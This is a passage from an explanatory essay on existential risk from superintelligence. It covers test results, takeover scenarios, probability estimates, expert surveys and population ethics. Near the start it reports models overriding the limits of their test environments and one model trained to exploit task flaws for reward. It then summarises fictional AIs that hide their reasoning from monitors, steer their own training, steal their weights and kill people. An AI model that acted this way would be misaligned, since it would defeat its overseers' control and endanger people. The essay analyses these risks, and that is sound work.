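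Training also appears to help. Anthropic had removed some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now calls the removal a mistake. A version of Mythos 5 trained on a broader set of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. On ordinary programming and data tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. These figures support the claim that models are becoming more reliable, but they also show that the problem was never limited to cybersecurity.

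Training can also directly make models behave worse. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to exploit flaws in its tasks to earn rewards. In a simplified replay of the OpenAI incident, that version carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did.

### From these models to a superintelligence

Experiments of this kind show that training can produce tendencies that developers did not intend. Anthropic, for example, did not want Mythos 5 to be reckless and did not catch how severe its recklessness was before release. They also show that some models override limits to finish a task, at rates that vary enormously between models and situations. Both findings make it more plausible that developers could build a superintelligence that they fail to align.

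These results are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would want other galaxies. The models in the Anthropic cases were pursuing goals that people had set and that would have been complete once the models found the hidden information. In that respect they resemble Gallow's milk-fetching agent more than a paperclip maximiser. However, Bostrom's example of the solar-system calculator also begins with an assigned task, and a reckless machine with no ambitions of its own could still seek ever more resources if someone gave it a task with no natural end. Short tests don't show whether a superintelligence would treat its tasks as finished.

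The longest delay in the preference experiments was five years, while a probe would need about three million years to reach Andromeda. Over such a period an AI might revise its goals or pass them on to successors, and no present model has had the chance to do either. A far more capable system could also have different preferences because its developers trained it differently. This uncertainty weakens reassuring extrapolations from today's models as much as alarming ones. Better behaviour in newer models suggests that similar models will behave better on similar tasks, but a superintelligence with no rivals would face choices that no test has offered, and it could probably tell when it was being tested.

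## Scenarios, probability estimates and surveys

Besides testing present systems, people have tried to judge the danger by writing detailed scenarios, assigning a probability to each step of the argument, and surveying experts. Most of this work concerns the first premise, that someone builds an unaligned superintelligence and loses control of it. The two best-known scenarios also describe the AI going into space.

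### Two stories that end in space

Part II of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about a fictional AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the company that makes Sable runs it overnight on 200,000 processors to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable begins to reason in a form the company's monitors cannot read. It also realises that if it repeats certain thoughts, the company's next round of training will strengthen them. Later copies, running on customers' computers, therefore follow its plan. They steal the file that defines Sable, get hold of 2,000 processors and start making money.

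Sable still needs people to keep its data centres running, so it designs a virus that gives them cancer about a month after a mild infection. Only copies of Sable can work out individual cures quickly enough. Within six months a tenth of humanity is dead, and robots begin to replace the missing workers. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself and becomes a superintelligence. It builds so many fusion reactors that the oceans boil, then turns the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and interstellar probes. Distant aliens who have kept control of their own AIs find their expansion blocked by galaxies it has already taken.

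*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company finds signs that its model Agent-4 is working against it. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes six to four to keep using the model. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. The successor and its Chinese counterpart later persuade both governments to replace the two AIs with a joint one, supposedly built to help everyone. In 2030 the joint AI kills nearly all of humanity with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. By 2035 rings of satellites made from planetary material circle the Sun, and Earth's civilisation "has a glorious future ahead of it—but not with us". The summary of *AI 2027* adds that the AI launches von Neumann probes.

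The two scenarios differ on what the AI does with what it takes. Sable wastes the galaxies it takes. The AI in *AI 2027* covers the Earth with laboratories and particle colliders, and keeps engineered human-like creatures in offices, where they approve of everything they see. Even in that scenario's more hopeful "slowdown" ending, where the American AI does what a small committee of people wants, it gives an unaligned Chinese AI resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation.

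### Why detail makes a story less likely

A coherent story is a good answer to someone who cannot imagine how software could kill anyone, because each event in it could follow from the last, but it is not evidence that the whole sequence is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book's online *Resources for Part II* that each choice they made in writing the story may seem plausible, but that after a few such choices the whole path is very improbable. If a story has ten turning points, each with a 70 percent chance given the ones before, the whole story has a 2.8 percent chance. With twenty turning points, the chance is less than 0.1 percent.

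Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending of their extinction scenario as a prediction. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains their distinction between hard calls, such as which moves the chess program Stockfish will use to beat an amateur, and easy calls, such as that it will win. Extinction could likewise be highly probable even if each of the many routes to it is improbable.

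The comparison assumes much of what is in dispute. Stockfish has a long record of winning, whereas no superintelligence has ever competed with humanity. Adding more routes to takeover also strengthens the argument less than it seems to if they all depend on the same premise. For example, a hundred takeover plots may all require an AI that seeks power over people. If the chance of such an AI is 10 percent, the chance that any of the plots happens is at most 10 percent. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, does not share the book's certainty, but thinks that even a 1 or 2 percent chance of everyone dying would be outlandish to tolerate.

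*AI 2027* is easier to check because it gives dates. It draws on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it describes its forecasts up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. It predicted that AI would be speeding up AI research by early 2026, mainly through coding. In October, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, described the role of coding agents in AI engineering as crucial, so the early part of the forecast has been broadly right. That is some reason to trust the trends. But the killing and the expansion into space depend on the AI's goals, which trends don't measure, and both scenarios simply assume that those goals extend beyond the Earth.

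### Arguments from history

Historical conquests show that humanity's large numbers do not guarantee its safety. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec Empire with a small expedition and the help of peoples the Aztecs had subdued. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred men during a civil war. But these examples cannot show how often conquest succeeds if they were chosen because it did. Both empires also fell partly to disease and internal division, and descendants of the conquered peoples are alive today. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats extinction as a claim that needs its own argument, beyond the argument for severe harm.

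Another common analogy is with chimpanzees. Humans control their fate, apparently because humans are more intelligent, so people should be wary of building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can shape the AIs they train. He also finds it encouraging that countries have largely held back from human cloning and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950.

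*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, argued there that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AIs much as spam filters block junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compared controlling superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine. Each analogy fits if one already accepts the speaker's view of whether people could recover from a mistake. History offers even less guidance on whether an AI catastrophe would extend beyond Earth, since every conqueror so far has been human and has wanted what humans want.

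### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith, for example, calculates his estimate step by step from six premises about the period up to 2070. The first concerns AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion.

| Premise | Probability, if the earlier ones are true | Chance that all so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
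| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that won't seek power are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

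Carlsmith published the figure of about 5 percent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He treated the estimate as tentative. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also worried that most of the people he talked to about AI risk had become his friends and colleagues because they were concerned about it.

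The figures are now mainly of historical interest. If a reader in late 2026 treats the first two premises as certain and keeps the original figures for the rest, the overall probability rises to 9.9 percent. Those remaining figures may also have changed, since this year's break-ins by AI models during tests make the fourth premise look more plausible, while the better behaviour of some newer models counts against the third.

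Carlsmith gave 95 percent to the sixth premise, the one that matters most to the argument from astronomical stakes, but admitted that he had not thought about it very much. He noted that it could be false if, for example, the AIs that took over were conscious and happy, or shared some human values. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from his overall estimate about how people might lose control, but very little about how bad that loss would be.

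### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, work in the other direction. They begin with an argument that has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then ask how humanity could survive, and find four ways:

- Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
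- Powerful AIs have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the AIs that would.

As Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, points out, most writers assume that humanity will survive and ask what might go wrong. Here the reader assumes destruction and asks what might prevent it. If a, b, c and d are the chances that each way works, given that the ones before it have failed, the risk is

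P(destruction) = (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d)

The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, but people may put very different numbers into it. Someone who is unsure about everything could answer "50 percent" to every question, and someone who distrusts specific stories about the future could give each one a low probability.

| Question | Answer to each part | Implied risk |
|---|---|---|
| Are Carlsmith's six premises true? | 50% | 1.6% |
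| Are Carlsmith's six premises true? | 80% | 26% |
| Are the two premises true? | 50% | 25% |
| Will each of the four survival stories work? | 50% | 6% |
| Will each of the four survival stories work? | 20% | 41% |
| Will each of the four survival stories work? | 10% | 66% |

Complete uncertainty thus gives anything from 1.6 to 25 percent, depending only on how many parts the question is split into. Carlsmith knew of this problem and rewrote his argument twice, once with three premises instead of six and once with every premise stated as good news. All the versions gave about 5 percent, but he had adjusted his answers to be consistent, so this was a weak test.

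The two methods also treat overlooked possibilities differently. Carlsmith's total leaves out any catastrophe that doesn't fit his premises, so he calls it a lower bound. Cappelen and colleagues count any way of surviving that they haven't thought of as destruction, so the philosopher Leonard Dung called their result an upper bound. In their replies to critics, they agree in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They argue that if you list the obvious reasons a friend might skip your party, it would be odd for the friend to skip it for some other reason. The comparison favours their case, because people know from experience why friends skip parties but have no such experience with superintelligence.

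They do accept Dung's suggestion of a fifth survival story, in which aligned AIs hold back the unaligned ones. If it has a 20 percent chance of working, like the other four, the risk falls from 41 to 33 percent. In their simple model of this story, each superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has an even chance of getting all the resources or none. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, humanity is certain to get about half. Someone who values galaxies in proportion to their number should be indifferent between having one superintelligence and having many, while someone who values survival most should much prefer many. The advantage of having many shrinks if the AIs fight or if the aligned ones are weaker.

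Neither total can be used as the probability of a cosmic loss. Carlsmith's estimate includes permanent disempowerment as well as death, but only covers the period up to 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years, but because they ask about the destruction of humanity, they would count a future in which people keep the Earth and lose the rest of the universe as survival.

### What experts expect

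The largest body of expert opinion comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, which is higher because a minority gave large numbers. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). The question that produced the 37.8 percent figure assumed that AI would come to outperform humans at every task, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis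 and colleagues, 2025).

Wording had an even larger effect on the dates the same researchers gave. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median estimates for the full automation of labour and for machines matching people at their work differed by more than 69 years. The researchers probably had no settled forecast, since the two questions are so similar.

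In 2025, the median expert on a newer panel set up by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as a "technology of the century". A quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 percent. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. A single early success cannot show that 30 percent was unreasonable. It does count against the slower forecasts, at least in mathematics, but it is not evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

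*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates of the probability of extinction or a similar disaster, which range from under 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two recent high estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Breaking such estimates into parts does not always add evidence. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) matches Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of 70 percent with four component probabilities, of 95, 80, 80 and 80 percent, that together give 73 percent, but its authors know of no expert who has been asked for the components.

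In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that experts disagree about existential risk from AI partly because they differ in how much they know about the main arguments in AI safety. Field also found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they cannot. Familiarity with the arguments may well lead to concern, but a survey of this kind cannot separate that effect from the tendency of concerned people to read more about the subject.

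In the podcast study, Koçak and colleagues compared 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides seldom differed over values. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from failures. New evidence could in principle resolve much of their disagreement, but evidence alone could not settle the cosmic claim, because the worth of a universe full of machines depends on values as well as facts.

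None of these surveys asked what would happen beyond the Earth, so they are evidence only about the first premise. A researcher who thinks an AI would not spread to other stars, one who expects it to fill a billion galaxies with nothing of value, and one who thinks its civilisation would be better than ours could all have answered "5 percent".

### What the public thinks

The figures from the public are less informative because the respondents chose to take part. Among readers of the website Live Science who answered a 2025 poll, 46 percent wanted AI development halted because of existential risks. Before the discussion at a public event at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean. People who go to an event about AI risk are likely to be worried already.

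In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone wanted to prevent extinction, but most people saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead than between 80 percent dead and everyone dead. They thought mainly about the deaths, and much less about the generations who would never live.

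More people judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, and most did so when told that humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future. Their answers therefore depended on V, in the earlier notation. High public worry about extinction is not evidence that people accept astronomical stakes, though many may move somewhat towards the idea once someone describes the future that would be lost.

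### Doubts about the whole exercise

Both stories rely on an AI that improves itself very quickly. Rendall and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but call Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) perhaps one of the two strongest pieces against it. Thorstad expects self-improvement to slow down because good ideas get harder to find, some research steps cannot be hurried, and hardware runs into physical limits.

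A toy model shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose that every time AI becomes twice as good at research, it does the same work in half the time, but the next doubling takes r times as much work as the last. Each doubling then takes r/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year and r is 1.5, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If r is 3, the second takes eighteen months and the third more than two years. Everyone accepts that there are limits. Even *AI 2027* includes an example in which the cost of training a model halves only five to ten times before progress stalls, which would still make training 32 to 1,000 times cheaper.

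AI's results in mathematics this year are evidence against an early plateau, since human mathematicians had failed for generations to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The results are weaker evidence of a self-accelerating loop, which requires AI to become better at improving AI. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on such a loop, and neither does the cosmic claim, since a century's delay would put only about 300 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of reach. Slow progress would help mainly by giving people more time to learn how to align AI.

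In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They say inventions spread only as fast as companies and governments can absorb them. Rendall and colleagues mention other scholars with similar doubts, who point out that even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production.

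The mathematics fits this view, because a computer can check a proof without a factory, a clinical trial or a regulator, so fast progress should show up there first. The objection also applies to *AI 2027*, where the AI needs years of robot-building before it can do without people. In the story, governments get round this by waiving the usual rules in special economic zones. But slow adoption gives less protection against an AI that takes what it needs, as Sable does. Adler quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, a sceptic about catastrophe, who agrees "100 percent" that an AI will probably escape from a laboratory one day and do significant damage. Lee doubts that the damage could extend to extinction, because he doubts that such high intelligence makes that much difference.

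Other critics dismiss the scenarios as speculation. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warn that concentrating on extinction in the distant future may keep people from dealing with the harm AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that this kind of criticism gets plenty of attention in the media and much less from academics, and tries to put it in a form that philosophers can assess. The warning is about priorities, so it could be right even if the risk were real, and it gives no reason to think the risk is small. A resemblance to science fiction is no reason either, since a computer-generated solution to a Millennium problem would also have resembled science fiction a few years ago.

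Carlsmith raises a better version of the complaint against himself. He has a sense that visions of the future "of this type" usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. Researchers can at least look for early signs of a loss of control in each new generation of models, but they have no early results to check the theories and engineering calculations described earlier about what an AI would do with distant galaxies.

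## The moral argument about how much would be lost

If an unaligned AI took the reachable universe, the size of the loss would depend on V, the value of the future that people would otherwise have had. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom estimated part of V by counting lives. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, because the larger the region, the more likely it is that another civilisation has settled part of it first.

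### Counting the lives

Bostrom's higher estimate is for simulated people, whose minds would run on computers and whose experiences he assumes would be like ours. The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. The number of minds that could run at once is therefore

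10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each life lasts a century, every century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so that is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

Nobody knows whether simulated people would have experiences, so Bostrom also gives an estimate for biological people. If 10¹⁰ of them could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ at a time, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10¹³ lives, over a thousand times the present population of the Earth. He thinks the exact figures matter less than the fact that they are huge.

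In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended the count to the whole reachable universe. In the passage, reproduced in *How big is the cosmic endowment*, he first counts biological people. He supposes that one star in ten has a habitable planet and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. If each person lives a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives per planet, or about 4 × 10³⁵ in 4 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way. He then imagines surrounding the stars with solar collectors and using the energy to run simulated minds. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, this would power at least 10⁸⁵ operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ lives at about 10²⁷ operations each.

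Bostrom calls this estimate a lower bound, but it assumes that no other civilisation gets there first. A commenter on the passage doubts that anyone can count future minds this way, since digital beings might be almost immortal or live in swarms without clear individuals. The stakes would be large even if nobody left the Earth. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that a stable population would add up to 500 trillion people over 10 million years.

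### Why safety outweighs speed

These figures seem to favour settling space as fast as possible, since arriving one second earlier would add 10²⁹ lives. Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters far more. Let T be the number of years for which a civilisation could use the stars, and p the chance that it ever gets to do so. Suppose a policy raises p by one percentage point but delays the start by d years. If the stars produce value at a steady rate, the policy breaks even when

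(p + 0.01)(T − d) = pT, which gives d = 0.01T / (p + 0.01)

Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilization had one billion years to use them and a 99 percent chance of surviving to do so, raising that chance by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. If the chance were 50 percent, the same increase would be worth a delay of nearly 20 million years. Bostrom uses this reasoning to claim that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. At Ord's rate for the loss of reachable galaxies, the break-even delay would be about 50 million years.

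The number of lives does not appear in this equation, so safety would outweigh speed by the same margin whether the supercluster could hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸. The size of that number matters only when someone weighs future lives against present ones.

Bostrom addressed his argument mainly to utilitarians, who think people should do whatever produces the most well-being. It relies on the total view, according to which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it. He concluded that for people who accept both views, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

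### What the argument assumes

Bostrom assumes the future lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, because most people think present lives are usually worth living, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably provide better ones. But a minority of terrible lives could outweigh the rest. If a good life counts as 1 and a terrible one as −10, the total is negative once more than one life in eleven is terrible. Some critics say nobody can predict whether distant lives will be good, because technology changes the conditions of life faster than people learn to use it wisely. If the expected value of each life is zero, the expected value of 10⁵⁸ lives is also zero, though improving those lives could then matter enormously.

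Bostrom also assumes that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, one percentage point less existential risk would be worth a delay of only one or two years. He says his conclusion could still hold with some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny. At one part in a million a year, 10³⁸ lives lived 50 million years from now would count as much as about 10¹⁶ lives today. At ten times that rate, they would count for practically nothing. Utilitarians usually reject discounting of this kind.

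The assumption that well-being adds up across people is more controversial, because it leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim, as Arrhenius states it in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, that for any population of people with very high welfare there is a better one in which everyone has very low positive welfare. Ten billion people with 100 units of well-being each have a trillion units in total. Two trillion people with one unit each have twice as much, so the total view ranks their world higher, even though their lives are barely worth living.

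Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considered avoiding this by capping how much value extra people can add in any period. If ten billion people were enough to reach the cap, settling other galaxies would add nothing to the value of a given century. Extinction would still be an enormous loss, since ten billion people on Earth for a billion years would be 10¹⁷ lives, but most of the additional loss from never settling space would disappear.

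Parfit found that such a limit creates another problem. He thought suffering could have no similar limit, because one more person in agony always makes things worse. Suppose a civilisation is much happier than ours, except that one person in ten billion has an illness that makes life not worth living. Among Bostrom's 10²³ biological people, ten trillion would have the illness. If happiness has a limit and suffering doesn't, a large enough civilisation of this kind is worse than no civilisation at all. Yet if the same people lived in different centuries, the result would be very good. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion and could not believe it.

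Bostrom answers doubts about adding up well-being by arguing that only one important part of what makes life good needs to add up. For example, total happiness might keep increasing as the population grew, even if variety stopped increasing.

### A war that kills everyone

The main rival to the total view is the person-affecting view, which holds that what matters is how outcomes affect people who exist or will exist anyway. Parfit's best-known example shows how the two views differ by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population of about 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much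 greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so almost all of its possible history is still ahead.

He expected utilitarians to agree with him because of all the happiness at stake. He also expected agreement from people who care less about the sum of happiness than about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, since the greatest achievements may still lie ahead. One can therefore accept his comparison without holding the total view. But these people have less reason than utilitarians do to want humanity to settle billions of galaxies, because a scientific theory does not become more valuable each time people on another planet learn it.

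Parfit's reasoning applies differently if an AI kills 99 percent of people and confines the rest to Earth forever. The survivors could rebuild, but on the total view nearly all of the future's potential value would already be lost.

The survey by Schubert and colleagues described earlier supports Parfit's guess about most people. Only 23 percent of the Britons who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order thought the step to extinction was the greater of the two. The share was 47 percent when the catastrophe made people unable to have children instead of killing them, though this difference was smaller in the United States.

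Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans and Chinese people for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* and found that 66 to 70 percent thought extinction within a century would be bad. Most of the others called it neither good nor bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those dying. But Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth among eight social problems, behind homelessness and law and order, and a short course in expected-value reasoning did not raise its priority. These surveys suggest that caring about future generations does not usually lead people to put extinction first, though surveys cannot establish which moral view is right.

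### Three views of extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and classifies moral views by how they evaluate each. On "equivalence views", extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On "further-loss views", it is also bad because of what the world loses by having no people in it. These include the total view, as well as views on which the further loss is unfinished science, lost art, or the disappearance of the only beings known to act for moral reasons. People who hold "pro-extinctionist views", nearly all of whom oppose killing, think a world without people would be better than one with them, because human lives contain too much suffering or because people ruin the lives of other species.

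Torres applies these views to several ways a superintelligence might end humanity, such as killing people with drones or engineered diseases, or using good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children.

| View | The AI kills everyone violently | The AI persuades everyone not to have children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the deaths and suffering | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Terrible, and the lost future may be far worse | Very bad |
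| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible while it happens, but the result is an improvement | Good |

If the AI killed everyone instantly and without warning, equivalence theorists would disagree about whether this harmed anyone, because some philosophers think death cannot harm a person who never experiences it.

Torres leans towards an equivalence view but still wants people to prevent such a catastrophe, because 8 billion deaths would be more horrific than anyone can fully imagine. People who knew everyone was dying would also lose the comfort, available in other disasters, of thinking that life will go on for somebody.

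An AI that spread through space would complicate these verdicts. If it dismantled the Earth for materials, it would destroy the other species that some pro-extinctionists hope to save. On person-affecting and equivalence views, the galaxies that people never settled would not count as a loss. But if the AI destroyed an alien civilisation, its members would be victims on any view that counts them as people, because they would have existed anyway. The person-affecting view therefore allows for a cosmic catastrophe too, but only if alien civilisations exist.

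### People who would never exist

The usual argument for not counting future lives is that people who never exist cannot miss anything. If an AI killed everyone tomorrow, it would wrong 8 billion people, but it could not wrong the 10⁵⁸ others who would never be born. People who hold the total view can accept this and still reply that a universe full of happy people may be a better outcome than an empty one.

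Another reply is that existence can be a benefit. A happy person has gained something from being born, even though never being born would not have been worse for that person. Most people accept the corresponding claim about misery, since they think parents have a reason not to conceive a child they know would live only in agony. Anyone who counts the bad things in a possible life but not the good things needs to explain why. But if creating a happy person is a benefit, creating enough of them might outweigh saving an existing person, which many people find hard to accept.

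The person-affecting view faces a serious difficulty that Parfit called the Non-Identity Problem. Large policies change when people have children and with whom, so different people are eventually born. Suppose a risky energy policy kills thousands of people several centuries from now. Under a safer policy, those people would never have been born. If their lives were worth living until the disaster, the risky policy was not worse for any of them, yet choosing it still seems wrong. Bostrom accepts that, on the person-affecting view, an act's effect on which people will exist gives no general moral reason to do it. Parfit looked for a theory that would solve this problem and also avoid the Repugnant and Absurd Conclusions, but said he had not found one.

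### Superintelligence for people now alive

In 2003 Bostrom also considered what his argument would imply under the person-affecting view. Extinction would cut an average of 40 years from each of about 6 billion lives, or 240 billion years in total. He considered this loss comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that the view can also count other losses, including the very long lives that some survivors might have.

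Bostrom thought those long lives could change the conclusion. If new technology stopped ageing soon enough, people alive today might live to share in the settlement of space. He thought it unwarranted to put the chance of this below about 1 percent, and the benefit to them could be enormous. They would lose it if humanity went extinct or if they died of old age before the technology arrived. Someone who holds the person-affecting view must therefore weigh speed against safety, while on the total view safety always comes first.

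Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, developed this into a series of models. He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for a fatal illness. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

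(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 percent

This result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

This choice is between launching now and never launching. In a more realistic model, safety research reduces the risk while people wait, and some of them die in the meantime. Bostrom's equations imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

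(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table applies this rule.

| Risk if launched now | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 20% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 8 months |
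| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9 years | Wait 7 years | Wait 20 months |
| 95% | Wait 31 years | Wait 15 years | Wait 10 years | Wait 2 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high. Even a 50 percent risk doesn't justify waiting if research cuts it by only 1 percent a year, because the gain in safety is too small to outweigh the deaths that occur in the meantime. Discounting later years of life usually lengthens the best delay, and so does aversion to risk. Old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable ones. Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. His rough advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning rapid development followed by a pause of perhaps months or a few years before full deployment.

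On the total view, the best delay for the same problem is much longer. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent, research cuts it by 20 percent a year, and each year of delay loses a billionth of the future's value. The best delay is then about 83 years, by which time the risk is a few parts in a billion. If humanity also faced a 0.1 percent yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, which a superintelligence would prevent, the best delay would fall to about 21 years, compared with seven in the person-affecting model.

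Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing ahead, a position Haggstrom finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom wrote in an opening note to the online version that he had also planned to analyse the impersonal perspective, which includes possible future generations, but left it for later work. In the online discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. He sees it as one possible part of a more plausible view.

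### Sacrificing people now

Critics often complain that the total view could justify almost any harm to people alive today. Suppose someone has to choose between a button that saves a billion people from electrocution and one that slightly reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe. If the future could hold 10⁵⁸ lives, cutting the risk by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, so the total view favours letting the billion people die. The problem also arises with ordinary probabilities, so refusing to act on tiny ones, as some people suggest, doesn't remove it. About 170,000 people die every day, so about 5 billion would die during an 83-year wait for superintelligence, which might have prevented many of those deaths.

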